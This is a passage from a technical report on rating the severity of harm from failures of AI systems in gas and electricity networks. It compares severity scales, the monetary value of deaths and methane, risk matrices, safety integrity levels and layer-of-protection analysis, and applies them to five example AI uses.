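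Stephens designed the formula for ruptures of high-pressure lines, and the law does not apply it to low-pressure mains. Using the true pressure during the accident would not have made the estimate much more useful. Even at 75 psi, the pressure of the gas supplied to the regulator stations, the formula gives a radius of only about 72 feet for a 12-inch main. The formula describes a fire at a broken pipe, but in the Merrimack Valley the harm came from appliances inside homes. The extent of the harm depended on how many homes the network supplied and how much pressure those appliances could withstand.

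The pressure controller in example use (a) would therefore get a very different class depending on which failure the engineers imagine. For a broken main, they will look at a strip about 12 feet wide along each pipe, but for too much pressure, they have to count every home in the district. In a hypothetical district of 3,000 homes, if one in 200 caught fire, the fire service would have to deal with 15 fires at once.

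Engineers can easily miss the worse failure because the equipment's obvious failure looks harmless. A formula cannot correct for that, so before anyone calculates a distance, people who know the network have to ask what else could go wrong, as DNV does in its hazard study of SGN's trials.

### Worst-case releases from chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) specifies which failure companies must assume when they estimate the harm a chemical accident could do. Its rules cover sites that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances, but not gas pipelines. For each process, the company must assume that the largest vessel or pipe loses all its contents, in weather that keeps a toxic cloud concentrated. It then calculates how far the release could travel before it becomes too weak to cause serious harm.

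The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining offsite impacts* requires the company to estimate the population within a circle of that radius to two significant digits and to note any schools, hospitals and prisons there. The calculation also helps determine which of three program levels applies. Program 1, which has the lightest duties, covers a process only if its worst-case release would not reach the public, it has had no accident with serious effects outside the site in the past five years, and the company has coordinated its emergency plans with local responders. Program 3, the strictest, covers processes in certain industries or under federal workplace rules for highly hazardous chemicals. Program 2 covers the rest.

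Likelihood has only a small role in this scheme, through the five-year accident record. An operator cannot get a plant into Program 1 by arguing that its worst case is extremely rare.

The EPA also restricts which safeguards a company may count when estimating the worst-case distance. A wall around a tank counts if it would survive the accident, but a shutdown system or relief valve does not, because it has to activate and might fail. Companies may count such equipment in the less extreme scenarios that Programs 2 and 3 also require.

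A gas company that applied this approach to use (a) would have to ignore the shut-off valve and assume that the full inlet pressure reaches every home. The controller could then never be in the lowest class, however reliable the valve. This is strict for a well-designed station, but it would have been right at Winthrop Avenue, where the backup regulator gave no protection.

### Customers, hours and deaths in a blackout

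A power failure has no obvious radius of harm. Electricity companies usually measure one by multiplying the number of customers who lose power by the number of hours they are without it. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a blackout on 28 April 2025 affected more than 50 million people, mainly in Spain and Portugal, for about ten hours. That is roughly 500 million person-hours, counting people instead of customers.

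This figure is only approximate. *Blackout in Spain* reports that some parts of Spain had power again by about 5 p.m., but that the country had recovered only 55% of its supply at 10:55 p.m., more than ten hours after the start. The total can also be about the same for very different emergencies, such as half a million people without power for six weeks. A hospital can also count as one customer, just like a flat.

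To find out how many people a blackout killed, researchers use data from other periods to estimate how many would have died without it, then subtract that from the actual number of deaths. The difference, called excess deaths, includes deaths that nobody connected with the power failure, such as that of a patient whose ambulance came late.

The 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City, a 28% increase in deaths, according to a study summarised in *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. The researchers suggested that people had to climb stairs when lifts stopped, waited longer for ambulances and found pharmacies closed. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* notes that rescuers freed people from lifts 800 times.

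*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, using statistical models trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 that allowed for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19. Officials had confirmed seven deaths. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the estimate. The study found no clear excess in Portugal, and none in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

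A year earlier, García-García and colleagues had estimated a similar number of excess deaths in Spain, 147, but their interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. They pointed out that comparable rises had occurred in previous years without a blackout. The two studies count largely the same deaths, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be. The blackout probably killed many more people than the official count, but the number could be a few dozen or a few hundred.

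Engineers should also be careful about applying a death rate from one blackout to another. New York had 90 deaths among about 8 million residents, or roughly 11 per million. At that rate, Spain, with about 48.6 million people, would have had nearly 550 excess deaths, more than three times Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate. The New York blackout lasted longer, and the Spanish one came in mild weather. Deaths also depend on who loses power. Among Florida nursing home residents after Hurricane Irma, those whose homes lost power had about 25% higher odds of dying within a week, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

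### The five uses under two assumptions

A failure in each of the five example uses could have these effects:

| Use | If the other safeguards work | If they all fail |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Pressure controller | Slightly more leakage, or low pressure in some homes | Overpressure in a few thousand homes |
| (b) Leak ranking | A late repair | An explosion in one or a few houses for each missed leak |
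| (c) Anomaly detector | Extra work for the control room | A blackout affecting millions |
| (d) Demand forecaster | The cost of reserve power | A blackout affecting millions |
| (e) Customer assistant | A second call | An explosion in one or a few houses for each missed report |

Ranking the five uses on the assumption that all the other safeguards work is not much help to a company with a limited safety budget, because none of the uses would belong in a high severity class. Assuming that all the safeguards fail is not much help either. A failure in any of the uses could then kill people, and the forecaster and the anomaly detector would rank above the pressure controller even though neither of them can operate equipment.

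It is more useful to assume that any safeguard sharing a sensor, power supply or software with the AI fails when the AI does, and that independent safeguards work. The pressure controller's class would then depend on details that are probably missing from a product description, such as where the shut-off valve's sensing line runs.

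## Ranking harm to people and harm to the environment together

A company that has estimated the harm from several possible failures still has to compare estimates in different units. One failure might kill two people, while another might release 5,000 tonnes of methane and hurt nobody nearby. Engineers usually use a severity scale with a few classes, each of which has a threshold for every kind of harm. Accidents in the same class count as equally severe, even if they cause different kinds of harm.

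### The US military's severity categories

The US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E has four categories. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) gives these thresholds:

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
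| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day's work | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Less than $100,000 |

The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current version of the standard and amends the 2012 text. Engineers use the categories for hardware. For software, they combine the categories with a measure of control authority.

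An accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's thresholds. The top category, Catastrophic, therefore includes accidents that cause a death, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a $10 million repair bill. The table has no numbers for "significant" or "moderate", so engineers have to judge those. It also has no category above a single death, so an accident that kills 500 people is ranked the same as one that kills one person.

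### The Aliso Canyon leak

In October 2015 a well began leaking at Aliso Canyon, an underground gas storage site on the northern edge of Los Angeles. The operator, Southern California Gas, took 112 days to stop the leak. Researchers from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, and their partners measured the methane from aircraft and on the ground, and put the total at 97,100 tonnes. At its peak, the leak doubled the Los Angeles Basin's methane emission rate.

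The figure in the California Air Resources Board's *Aliso Canyon leak emitted 109,000 metric tons of methane* is the upper end of the board's range. The board chose it because it expected the company to fund projects that would cut methane by the same amount. Nobody died at the time, but more than 4,600 households moved into temporary housing, according to *The Aliso Canyon disaster may have been the largest methane leak*, and air samples contained unusual levels of benzene, which causes cancer.

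The Merrimack Valley accident killed one person and put 22 in hospital. Whether Aliso Canyon was worse depends on how the two are compared.

### Four methods of comparison

The military standard ranks an accident by its worst single harm. The Merrimack Valley accident is Catastrophic because it killed someone. Aliso Canyon is less clear, because methane eventually breaks down in the air and an engineer could call the damage reversible. But the standard counts environmental liabilities as a monetary loss, and offsetting 109,000 tonnes would cost more than $10 million at any price above $92 a tonne. Aliso Canyon is therefore probably Catastrophic too, which would tie the two accidents. This method prevents a company from hiding a severe harm behind several mild ones, but it ignores every harm except the worst, so the 22 people in hospital don't affect the result.

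British guidance uses separate scales for people and the environment. *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments*, from CDOIF, a forum of industry, trade unions and regulators, covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Engineers rate the severity of environmental damage and the time nature would take to recover, each from 1 to 4, then use a table to combine the two ratings into a class from A to D. Each class has its own limits on frequency. For example, a spill that kills 2,000 sea birds from a population that recovers in five years is in class B. The risk is intolerable if such harm could happen more than once in 1,000 years, and broadly acceptable if it would happen less than once in 100,000 years.

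This method assumes that people can set a tolerable frequency for each kind of harm without comparing it to the others. The company has to meet separate limits for harm to people and harm to the environment, so nobody needs to decide how many bird deaths are as bad as one human death.

The Merrimack Valley accident ranks higher on the scale for people. Aliso Canyon would probably have no class on the environmental scale, which covers land, water, wildlife and historic buildings, but not the climate. CDOIF notes that assessors typically find that natural gas cannot cause a major accident to the environment, although an explosion might wreck a protected building. Adding the climate to the scale would give Aliso Canyon a class, but each accident would then come first on one scale, and a company that can only afford one improvement needs an overall order. For risks between the two limits, the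 guideline lets companies value the benefits to people and the environment in money, multiply each by a factor of 1 to 10 that rises as the risk approaches the intolerable limit, and add them up.

Converting both kinds of harm to money requires a price for a death and a price for a tonne of methane. Economists base the price of a death on what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That amount is the current US value of a statistical life, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026.

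EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimated the worldwide damage from the warming caused by one more tonne of methane, including harm to health, crops and property. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* puts this damage at $2,000 for a tonne released in 2025, with a range of $1,600 to $2,700 depending on how heavily analysts discount future damage.

If both accidents had happened in 2025, the death in the Merrimack Valley would count as $14.2 million and the methane from Aliso Canyon as about $194 million (97,100 tonnes × $2,000 a tonne). This reverses the order, as would any methane price above about $146 a tonne. The $2,000 price is in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

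However, this comparison leaves out the injuries, damaged buildings and evacuation in the Merrimack Valley. If these cost more than $180 million, or about $3,600 for each of the 50,000 people asked to leave home, the Merrimack Valley would rank first again. Adding the cost of rehousing the families near Aliso Canyon could then reverse the order.

The value of a statistical life is current US policy, but the government no longer maintains a standard value for greenhouse gas damage. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), a White House memo, told federal agencies not to put a money value on these emissions except in rare cases, on the grounds that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public.

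The official US value for a ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden, Lisa Friedman reported, though the physical harm from a ton changed far less. These estimates are unstable, but leaving methane out of the sum amounts to pricing it at zero, which is also a guess, and probably a worse one. In 2008 a US appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule for a similar omission, writing that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". Chemnick (2026) reported in *The awkward exception in EPA's climate repeal* that, even without a price on methane, the EPA plans to keep regulating it at oil and gas sites, as Congress explicitly directed.

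A company that gives human life strict priority doesn't have to put a price on either kind of harm. It compares deaths first and considers the environment only to break a tie, which assumes that no amount of environmental damage can outweigh one death. The Merrimack Valley accident therefore ranks above the Aliso Canyon leak, and still would if the leak had released ten times as much gas. The rule is harder to defend for small probabilities, because a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody would take precedence over the near-certain loss of a wetland. In practice, somebody has to choose a probability below which a risk to life no longer counts.

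| Method | Merrimack Valley | Aliso Canyon | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst category decides | Catastrophic | Probably Catastrophic | Neither |
| Separate scales, as in Britain | One death | Probably no class | Merrimack Valley |
| Money, for the death and the methane only | $14.2 million | About $194 million | Aliso Canyon |
| Strict priority, immediate deaths only | 1 death | 0 deaths | Merrimack Valley |
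| Strict priority, including later deaths from ozone | 1 death | About 74 deaths | Aliso Canyon |

### Deaths that come later

The last row of the table reverses the order because methane also harms people's lungs. It helps form ozone near the ground, and long-term exposure to ozone raises the risk of dying from respiratory disease. McDuffie, Sarofim and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Cost of Ozone-Related Mortality Impacts From Methane Emissions*, combined five models of the atmosphere with population forecasts. They estimated 760 additional deaths per million tonnes of methane released in 2020, with a 95% interval of 330 to 1,200. At that rate, the gas from Aliso Canyon would kill about 74 people by the end of the century, with a range of 32 to 117.

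Nobody will ever know who these people are. They could live anywhere, because methane lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere, long enough to spread around the world. The estimate is uncertain, since McDuffie and colleagues took their risk figures from studies in Canada, Britain and the United States and applied them to every country. But even the lowest estimate is about 30 times the death toll in the Merrimack Valley. Anyone who gives strict priority to human life must either explain why these deaths should not count or accept that Aliso Canyon was worse.

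Valuing the ozone deaths in money adds about $1,800 per tonne, which would roughly double the EPA's value for 2020. That is about $2.4 million per death, less than a quarter of the US value the researchers started from, because they adjusted it to each country's income and discounted later deaths. Under strict priority, however, a death in Bangladesh in 2035 counts as much as one in Massachusetts in 2018. Clark goes further than discounting and tells agencies to consider only effects inside the United States unless the law requires more.

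### Many small leaks

All other sources in the Los Angeles Basin together emit about four times as much methane in a year as the Aliso Canyon leak released, according to EarthSky's *Biggest ever US methane leak from California blowout*.

An AI system could add to this kind of leakage without causing anything that looks like an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in example use (a) keeps the pressure slightly too high and a district leaks an extra 5 tonnes of methane a year. At $2,000 of climate damage a tonne, this comes to $10,000 a year, which is Negligible on the military scale if such damage counts as a monetary loss. If the company runs copies of the model in 200 districts, the extra leakage is 1,000 tonnes a year and the damage is $2 million, which makes the same fault Critical. At the rate McDuffie and colleagues estimated, that leakage would also cause about three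 deaths every four years.

CDOIF has a partial answer to this problem. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the accidents at a site that could seriously harm the same river or habitat, so a company cannot divide one large risk into many acceptable ones. But they only count accidents that are each serious enough to pass the threshold, and they exclude continuous emissions, which other laws cover. These exclusions make sense for a chemical plant that also needs a pollution permit. For a model that runs in many places, it is better to rate a fault by the total harm it would cause across all the copies before the company noticed it.

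### Damage with no human victim

Under the British guideline, an accident can count as major even if it hurts nobody. It qualifies if it kills at least 100 sea birds (500 if they are gulls), or kills or badly impairs at least five sea mammals, provided recovery takes more than a year.

Suppose a spill destroys most of an internationally important wetland for more than 20 years but injures nobody. In Britain, the spill would fall in class D, the strictest class, and would be intolerable if expected more than once in 100,000 years. On the military scale, it would be Catastrophic if engineers judged the damage irreversible. A ranking that always puts human life first would place it below any accident that kills someone. If harms were ranked by monetary value, its position would depend on the cost of restoring the wetland and how much people would pay to keep it.

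One argument for counting environmental damage in its own right is that nobody can trace all its effects on people. The EPA acknowledges that its estimates leave out most damage from extreme weather, as well as ocean acidification and possible tipping points, which in effect values them at zero. Classifying damage by its area and recovery time doesn't require tracing these effects. Many people also believe that animals and habitats matter whether or not humans benefit from them. The EU AI Act counts serious harm to the environment as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt.

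Critics can reply that somebody still has to decide how much habitat damage belongs in the same class as a death. CDOIF set its recovery times through discussion and expert judgement, with reference to other legal requirements. A company that follows such a scale might spend money on protecting birds that could have saved people, even though nobody decided that this was the better choice.

Counting the environment only through its value to people makes the trade-off between harm to people and harm to the environment explicit. A company can compare the value of a new shut-off valve with that of an extra leak repair crew in money, and a wetland still counts to the extent that people value it. However, people can only pay for what they know about and can afford, and nobody can ask those who are not yet born.

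For gas networks, this disagreement matters less than it seems to, because much of the harm from methane reaches people through heat, damaged crops and ozone. Someone who cares only about people should therefore still treat a very large leak as severe, as long as they include people who live far away or die decades later. The two views differ much more over the wetland.

### Why the class numbers cannot simply be added or multiplied

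Severity classes often have numbers, but these give only the order of the classes, not the distance between them, so adding them can mislead. On the military scale 1 is the worst, so two Critical accidents (2 + 2) add up to 4, the number for Negligible. If the numbers were reversed, two Marginal accidents would add up to 4, the same as one Catastrophic accident, although their combined cost could be less than $2 million and a Catastrophic loss starts at $10 million.

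Multiplying a severity rank by a likelihood rank has the same problem. Suppose an accident with severity rank 4 costs $1 billion and happens once in 10,000 years, giving it a likelihood rank of 1. Another, with severity rank 2, costs $500,000 and happens once in 1,000 years, giving it a likelihood rank of 2. Both score 4, but the first costs an average of $100,000 a year and the second $500.

The military standard avoids this arithmetic by listing a risk level for every combination of severity and probability, but a list can also hide large differences. In the Improbable row, a hazard that could kill someone and one that could make someone miss a day's work both have a risk level of Medium.

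Adding ranks can work if every step on the scale multiplies the harm by about the same amount. The British table gives the same classes as adding the ranks for severity and duration would. For example, ranks of 2 and 4, 3 and 3, and 4 and 2 all lead to class C. Adding is reasonable for sea birds, where the thresholds rise tenfold at each step, from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. It is harder to justify for drinking water, where the first step multiplies the lost supply by 10,000 and the next by 100.

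Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, recommend ranking AI harms because precise scores are often arbitrary. They cite research showing that curators of an AI incident database often gave the same incident different severity ratings. With ranks, people only have to agree on the order of harms, although those who disagree about a rating may disagree about the order too. An agreed order is enough for a company to decide which harm to examine first, but not to work out how many small leaks are as bad as one explosion.

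### The five uses under the four methods

The worst-category method puts all five example uses, including the customer assistant, in the Catastrophic category because each could kill people if every other safeguard failed. Converting harm to money and giving strict priority to life both separate the uses by the number of deaths. At the US value, a gas explosion that kills one person would count as $14.2 million, and the 167 excess deaths estimated for the Spanish blackout would count as about $2.4 billion. The anomaly detector and the demand forecaster would therefore rank far above the customer assistant.

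The methods disagree more about routine errors that occur while the independent safeguards are working. A pressure controller that wastes gas, or a leak ranking that delays a repair, may harm nobody nearby. The British environmental scale and a strict priority for immediate deaths would give these errors almost no weight, while pricing the methane could rank them among the larger harms the company causes.

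## Setting the required reliability from the severity of harm

A gas company needs more than a severity class to work out how reliable a shut-off valve has to be. It also has to decide how often it could tolerate an accident of that severity, and estimate how often the valve will have to act. Many companies begin with a risk matrix, a table that combines severity and likelihood, but critics consider these tables unreliable even for ranking risks.

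### Risk matrices

A risk matrix has severity classes along one side and likelihood classes along the other. Each cell's colour, usually green, yellow or red, shows the priority of the hazards in it. Process safety has no industry or government standard for these matrices, according to the consultancy Primatech, so companies choose the classes and colours by intuition.

Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can give the higher priority to the smaller of two risks. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Suppose severity and likelihood both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. On a graph of severity against likelihood, hazards with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe hazard has to be rarer to carry the same risk. The matrix's cells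 have horizontal and vertical edges that cannot follow this curve, so some hazards in a low-priority cell carry more risk than some in the higher-priority cell next to it.

Cox looked for colourings that at least avoid the worst mistakes. Every red hazard should carry more risk than every green one, a gradual rise in severity and likelihood should pass through yellow between green and red, and hazards of equal risk should share a colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. A cell is green if either severity or likelihood is in the lowest class, red if both are in the highest, and yellow otherwise.

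Even this matrix rates some larger risks below smaller ones. If each scale is divided into three equal parts, a hazard with a severity of 0.95 and a likelihood of 0.3 is green, with a risk of 0.285. A hazard that scores 0.35 on both scales is yellow, but its risk is only about 0.12.

Risk matrices make worse errors when severe hazards tend to be rarer than mild ones, as explosions are rarer than small leaks. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix has its dividing lines at 0.5, and every hazard's severity and likelihood add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 has a risk of 0.035, but its high severity puts it above the lowest cell. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 has four times the risk but falls in the lowest cell. In this example, every hazard in the lowest cell has a higher risk than every hazard outside it. Cox called matrices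 "worse than useless" in such cases, because a company would do better by choosing at random.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of Cox's that uses an older version of the US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency class. The one-ounce leak is Negligible in severity, so its risk is Medium, while the 10-pound leak is at least Marginal, so its risk is High. But the first machine leaks 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

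People who use risk matrices mostly defend them as a way to direct attention. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says they let senior managers quickly see the most significant issues without being swamped with information about the rest. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, strongly recommends them to AI developers, partly because they are easy to use and can cover very different kinds of risk. Julian Talbot (2018), who also defends them, concedes that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them.

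Cox disputed this defence too. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, he wrote that matrices do not necessarily focus attention on the most serious problems, because high severity and low likelihood may often occur together in practice. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices did not always communicate better than plain text, although labels that reflected the unequal steps between classes helped.

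A risk matrix is still a reasonable way to set the agenda for a meeting, but it is a poor basis for dividing a safety budget. Krisper would replace it with estimated ranges for likelihood and loss, which a computer can combine by simulation. This method works if someone can estimate the ranges.

### A tolerable frequency for each severity

A matrix is easier to defend if its classes have numbers and each cell states whether a risk is tolerable, without ranking it against others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published one in 2009 in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot and exploded. It considers one accident scenario at a time:

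| Deaths in the accident | Broadly acceptable if less frequent than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 100,000 years) |
| 2 to 10 | 10⁻⁶ a year (once in a million years) |
| 11 to 50 | 10⁻⁷ a year (once in 10 million years) |

When a risk is above these limits, up to 10⁻⁴ a year for one death, the company has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each step down the table. Engineers take as given the social judgement about whether ten deaths in one accident deserve a stricter limit than ten separate deaths.

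Environmental harm has its own frequency limits, as in the CDOIF guideline. For the two worst of six categories, which include serious contamination of a river and widespread damage to land, a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year is acceptable and one above 10⁻⁴ a year is not. The category descriptions do not mention the climate either.

### Safety integrity levels

The next step is to turn the tolerable frequency into a requirement for a particular safeguard. The main international standard for electrical and electronic equipment, including software, is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, which IEC (2022) defines as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A related standard, IEC 61511, applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries.

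Both standards use safety integrity levels (SILs), four grades of how reliable a safety function must be. The grade applies to the whole function. In a high-pressure shutoff, for example, this includes the sensor that detects the pressure, the logic that triggers the shutoff and the valve that closes, so a very reliable valve cannot make up for a sensor that often fails.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Cut in accident frequency | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously |
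|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The second column is for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shut-off. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for them:

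required probability of failure per demand = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year

In the IEC's example, a failure would kill one person about every 10 years. Adding a SIL 1 function that fails once in 80 demands reduces this to about one death every 800 years.

A SIL also sets requirements for how people specify, design and maintain the function. Parts that wear out fail at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A mistake in the design or software causes systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them to the specification and more than 60% to faults already present when the equipment entered service. According to IEC, SILs exist because systematic failures are important.

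The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on a revised first part, which clarifies the standard's scope on AI, closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

### Risk graphs

Companies often lack the figures for this formula. They can then use a risk graph, a decision tree in which the answers to four questions lead to SIL. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the classes:

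| Factor | Classes |
|---|---|
| Consequence | Minor injury; serious injury or one death; several deaths; many deaths |
| Exposure: how often people are in danger | Rarely to quite often; frequently to continuously |
| Avoidance: whether they can escape harm | Possible; scarcely possible |
| Demand rate: how often the dangerous event would occur without the function | Very low; low; high |

The graph's outcomes range from no special requirements to a finding that a single electronic system is not enough.

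In example use (a), a failure of the pressure controller would have a consequence of several deaths or many. Somebody is nearly always at home in a district of a few thousand houses, and residents would have little chance to escape a fire that starts in their own boiler. Only the demand rate depends on how well the AI works. According to its contents list (IEC, 2016), IEC 61511 has a separate section with graphs for environmental damage and a method for failures that cause more than one type of loss.

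Carmakers use a similar scheme, with levels from A to D. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, explains that it combines severity, exposure and how easily a driver could control the situation. Only the worst combination gets level D. A fault that could kill gets no level if the dangerous situation is very unlikely and the driver could easily cope. Lohn expects some systems to move to higher levels as cars become more automated, because the driver will be less able to step in. The required reliability then rises even though the severity stays the same. A gas company that stops asking engineers to approve set points similarly makes it harder for people to step in.

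Risk graphs share some weaknesses with matrices, since they also depend on broad classes and personal judgement. Krisper notes that lowering a borderline car component from level D to level C halves the development effort, which gives a company a reason to choose the optimistic answer when in doubt.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Layer-of-protection analysis replaces the classes with numbers. Engineers estimate how often something starts an accident, multiply by the probability that each protection layer fails, and compare the result with the tolerable frequency. The fuel storage guidance sets three conditions for counting a safeguard as a layer:

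- It must be effective, which means that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer.
- It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. Two safeguards that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one.
- It must be auditable, so that people can test whether it still works.

The following figures for example use (a) are illustrative and do not come from a real station. The example assumes that the AI controller sends a dangerous set point 0.1 times a year, or once in 10 years. Two mechanical devices can prevent an accident: a backup regulator and a relief valve that vents excess gas into the open air. Each fails once in 100 demands. To simplify the calculation, the example leaves out the shut-off valve for now and assumes that every overpressure kills someone.

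0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 10⁻⁵ accidents a year

This just meets the target of 10⁻⁵ for an accident that kills one person. If the accident would kill between two and ten people, the target is 10⁻⁶, and the same equipment misses it by a factor of ten. Adding one safety function at SIL 1, such as a separate pressure sensor that triggers an electrically operated valve, would meet the stricter target. The mechanical shut-off valve could do the same job if it met the three conditions. For 11 to 50 deaths, the station would need a further 100-fold reduction, which requires a function at the strict end of SIL 1 or better.

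The fuel storage guidance supports the figure of 0.1 a year. Even if an ordinary control system's record looks better, a company may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year, unless it designs and runs the system to the British version of IEC 61511. A gas company that followed this rule could not justify weaker valves by arguing that its AI controller rarely makes mistakes.

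The assumption that every overpressure kills is cautious. Engineers can multiply the result by the probability that gas ignites or that people are present, if they have evidence. But under the guidance, they should assume that nearby homes are fully occupied during night-time accidents.

The target also covers only one station. If a company has 200 such stations, each with an expected 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, it should expect an accident at one of them about once in 500 years. Assessing each station separately would not show this combined risk. Under the guidance, a site with ten or more tanks may need a separate assessment of the combined risk.

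### One fault that disables two layers

The calculation multiplies the probabilities, which is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the dangerous event is a false pressure reading, again once in 10 years, and that the main regulator and the backup both rely on it. Both then open together, as they did in the Merrimack Valley. The backup now fails every time, so its probability of failure is 1:

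0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 10⁻³ accidents a year

This is 100 times the target for one death and 1,000 times the target for two to ten.

Most stations would fall somewhere between these cases. Let β be the share of dangerous events that also disable the backup. The frequency is then 0.1 × [β + (1 − β) × 0.01] × 0.01:

| Share of events that disable the backup (β) | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
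| 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10 | 11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100 × 10⁻⁵ |

If just one event in 100 affects both regulators, the number of accidents doubles. Engineers who add up the failure rates of separate parts will miss this. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating the effect of common-cause failures in hardware (IEC, 2010), but the method does not cover every mistake that two devices can share, such as an error in the instructions for installing both.

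Severity sets the target, but whether the station meets it depends largely on how independent the layers are. In the worst case above, adding a SIL 1 function with its own sensor would cut the frequency from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, but there would be no reduction if the function used the same false reading. Connecting the backup regulator's sensing line to a different point instead, so that the false reading no longer affects it, would cut the frequency from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

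HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes the same fault in a unit that recovers petrol vapour at a fuel terminal. The unit's control system failed and held the inlet and outlet valves open, and petrol flowed through the unit and out of the air stack. The overfill protection ran through the same control system, so it failed too. The protection against overheating and the emergency shutdown also depended on that system. HSE told operators to inspect the equipment itself and compare it with the drawings and earlier risk assessments.

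IEC 61511 normally forbids a safety function from sharing a device with the control system if a single failure of that device could both cause the danger and disable the protection. A company may make an exception if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, so safety then depends heavily on the quality of the analysis. After Buncefield, HSE reviewed early layer-of-protection studies of fuel tanks and found that some ignored common-cause failures, counted the same operator twice or underestimated how often people make mistakes.

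### The five uses

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers can choose a safety integrity level (SIL) without knowing what is inside the control system. Engineers ask what happens if the system fails and what else could prevent the harm. Showing that an AI system achieves the SIL is a separate and much harder problem, because testing can cover only a limited number of hours and situations.

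The pressure controller (a) and the demand forecaster (d) are not safety functions. When either one produces a bad output, other equipment has to respond, such as a relief valve or the system that disconnects customers when supply runs short. The reliability requirement applies to that equipment, as long as it is independent of the AI.

The anomaly detector (c) needs its own requirement if the company counts it as a layer. Braband and Schäbe expect that an assistance system will normally need no SIL if a person can always override it. That makes sense for false alarms but not for missed warnings, because staff cannot override a warning that never appears. Under the fuel storage guidance, an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system can reduce the accident frequency by at most a factor of ten, and only if the operator has the time and means to act.

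For the leak ranking (b), a new inspection counts as an independent layer only if the model's output does not determine which leaks the inspectors visit.

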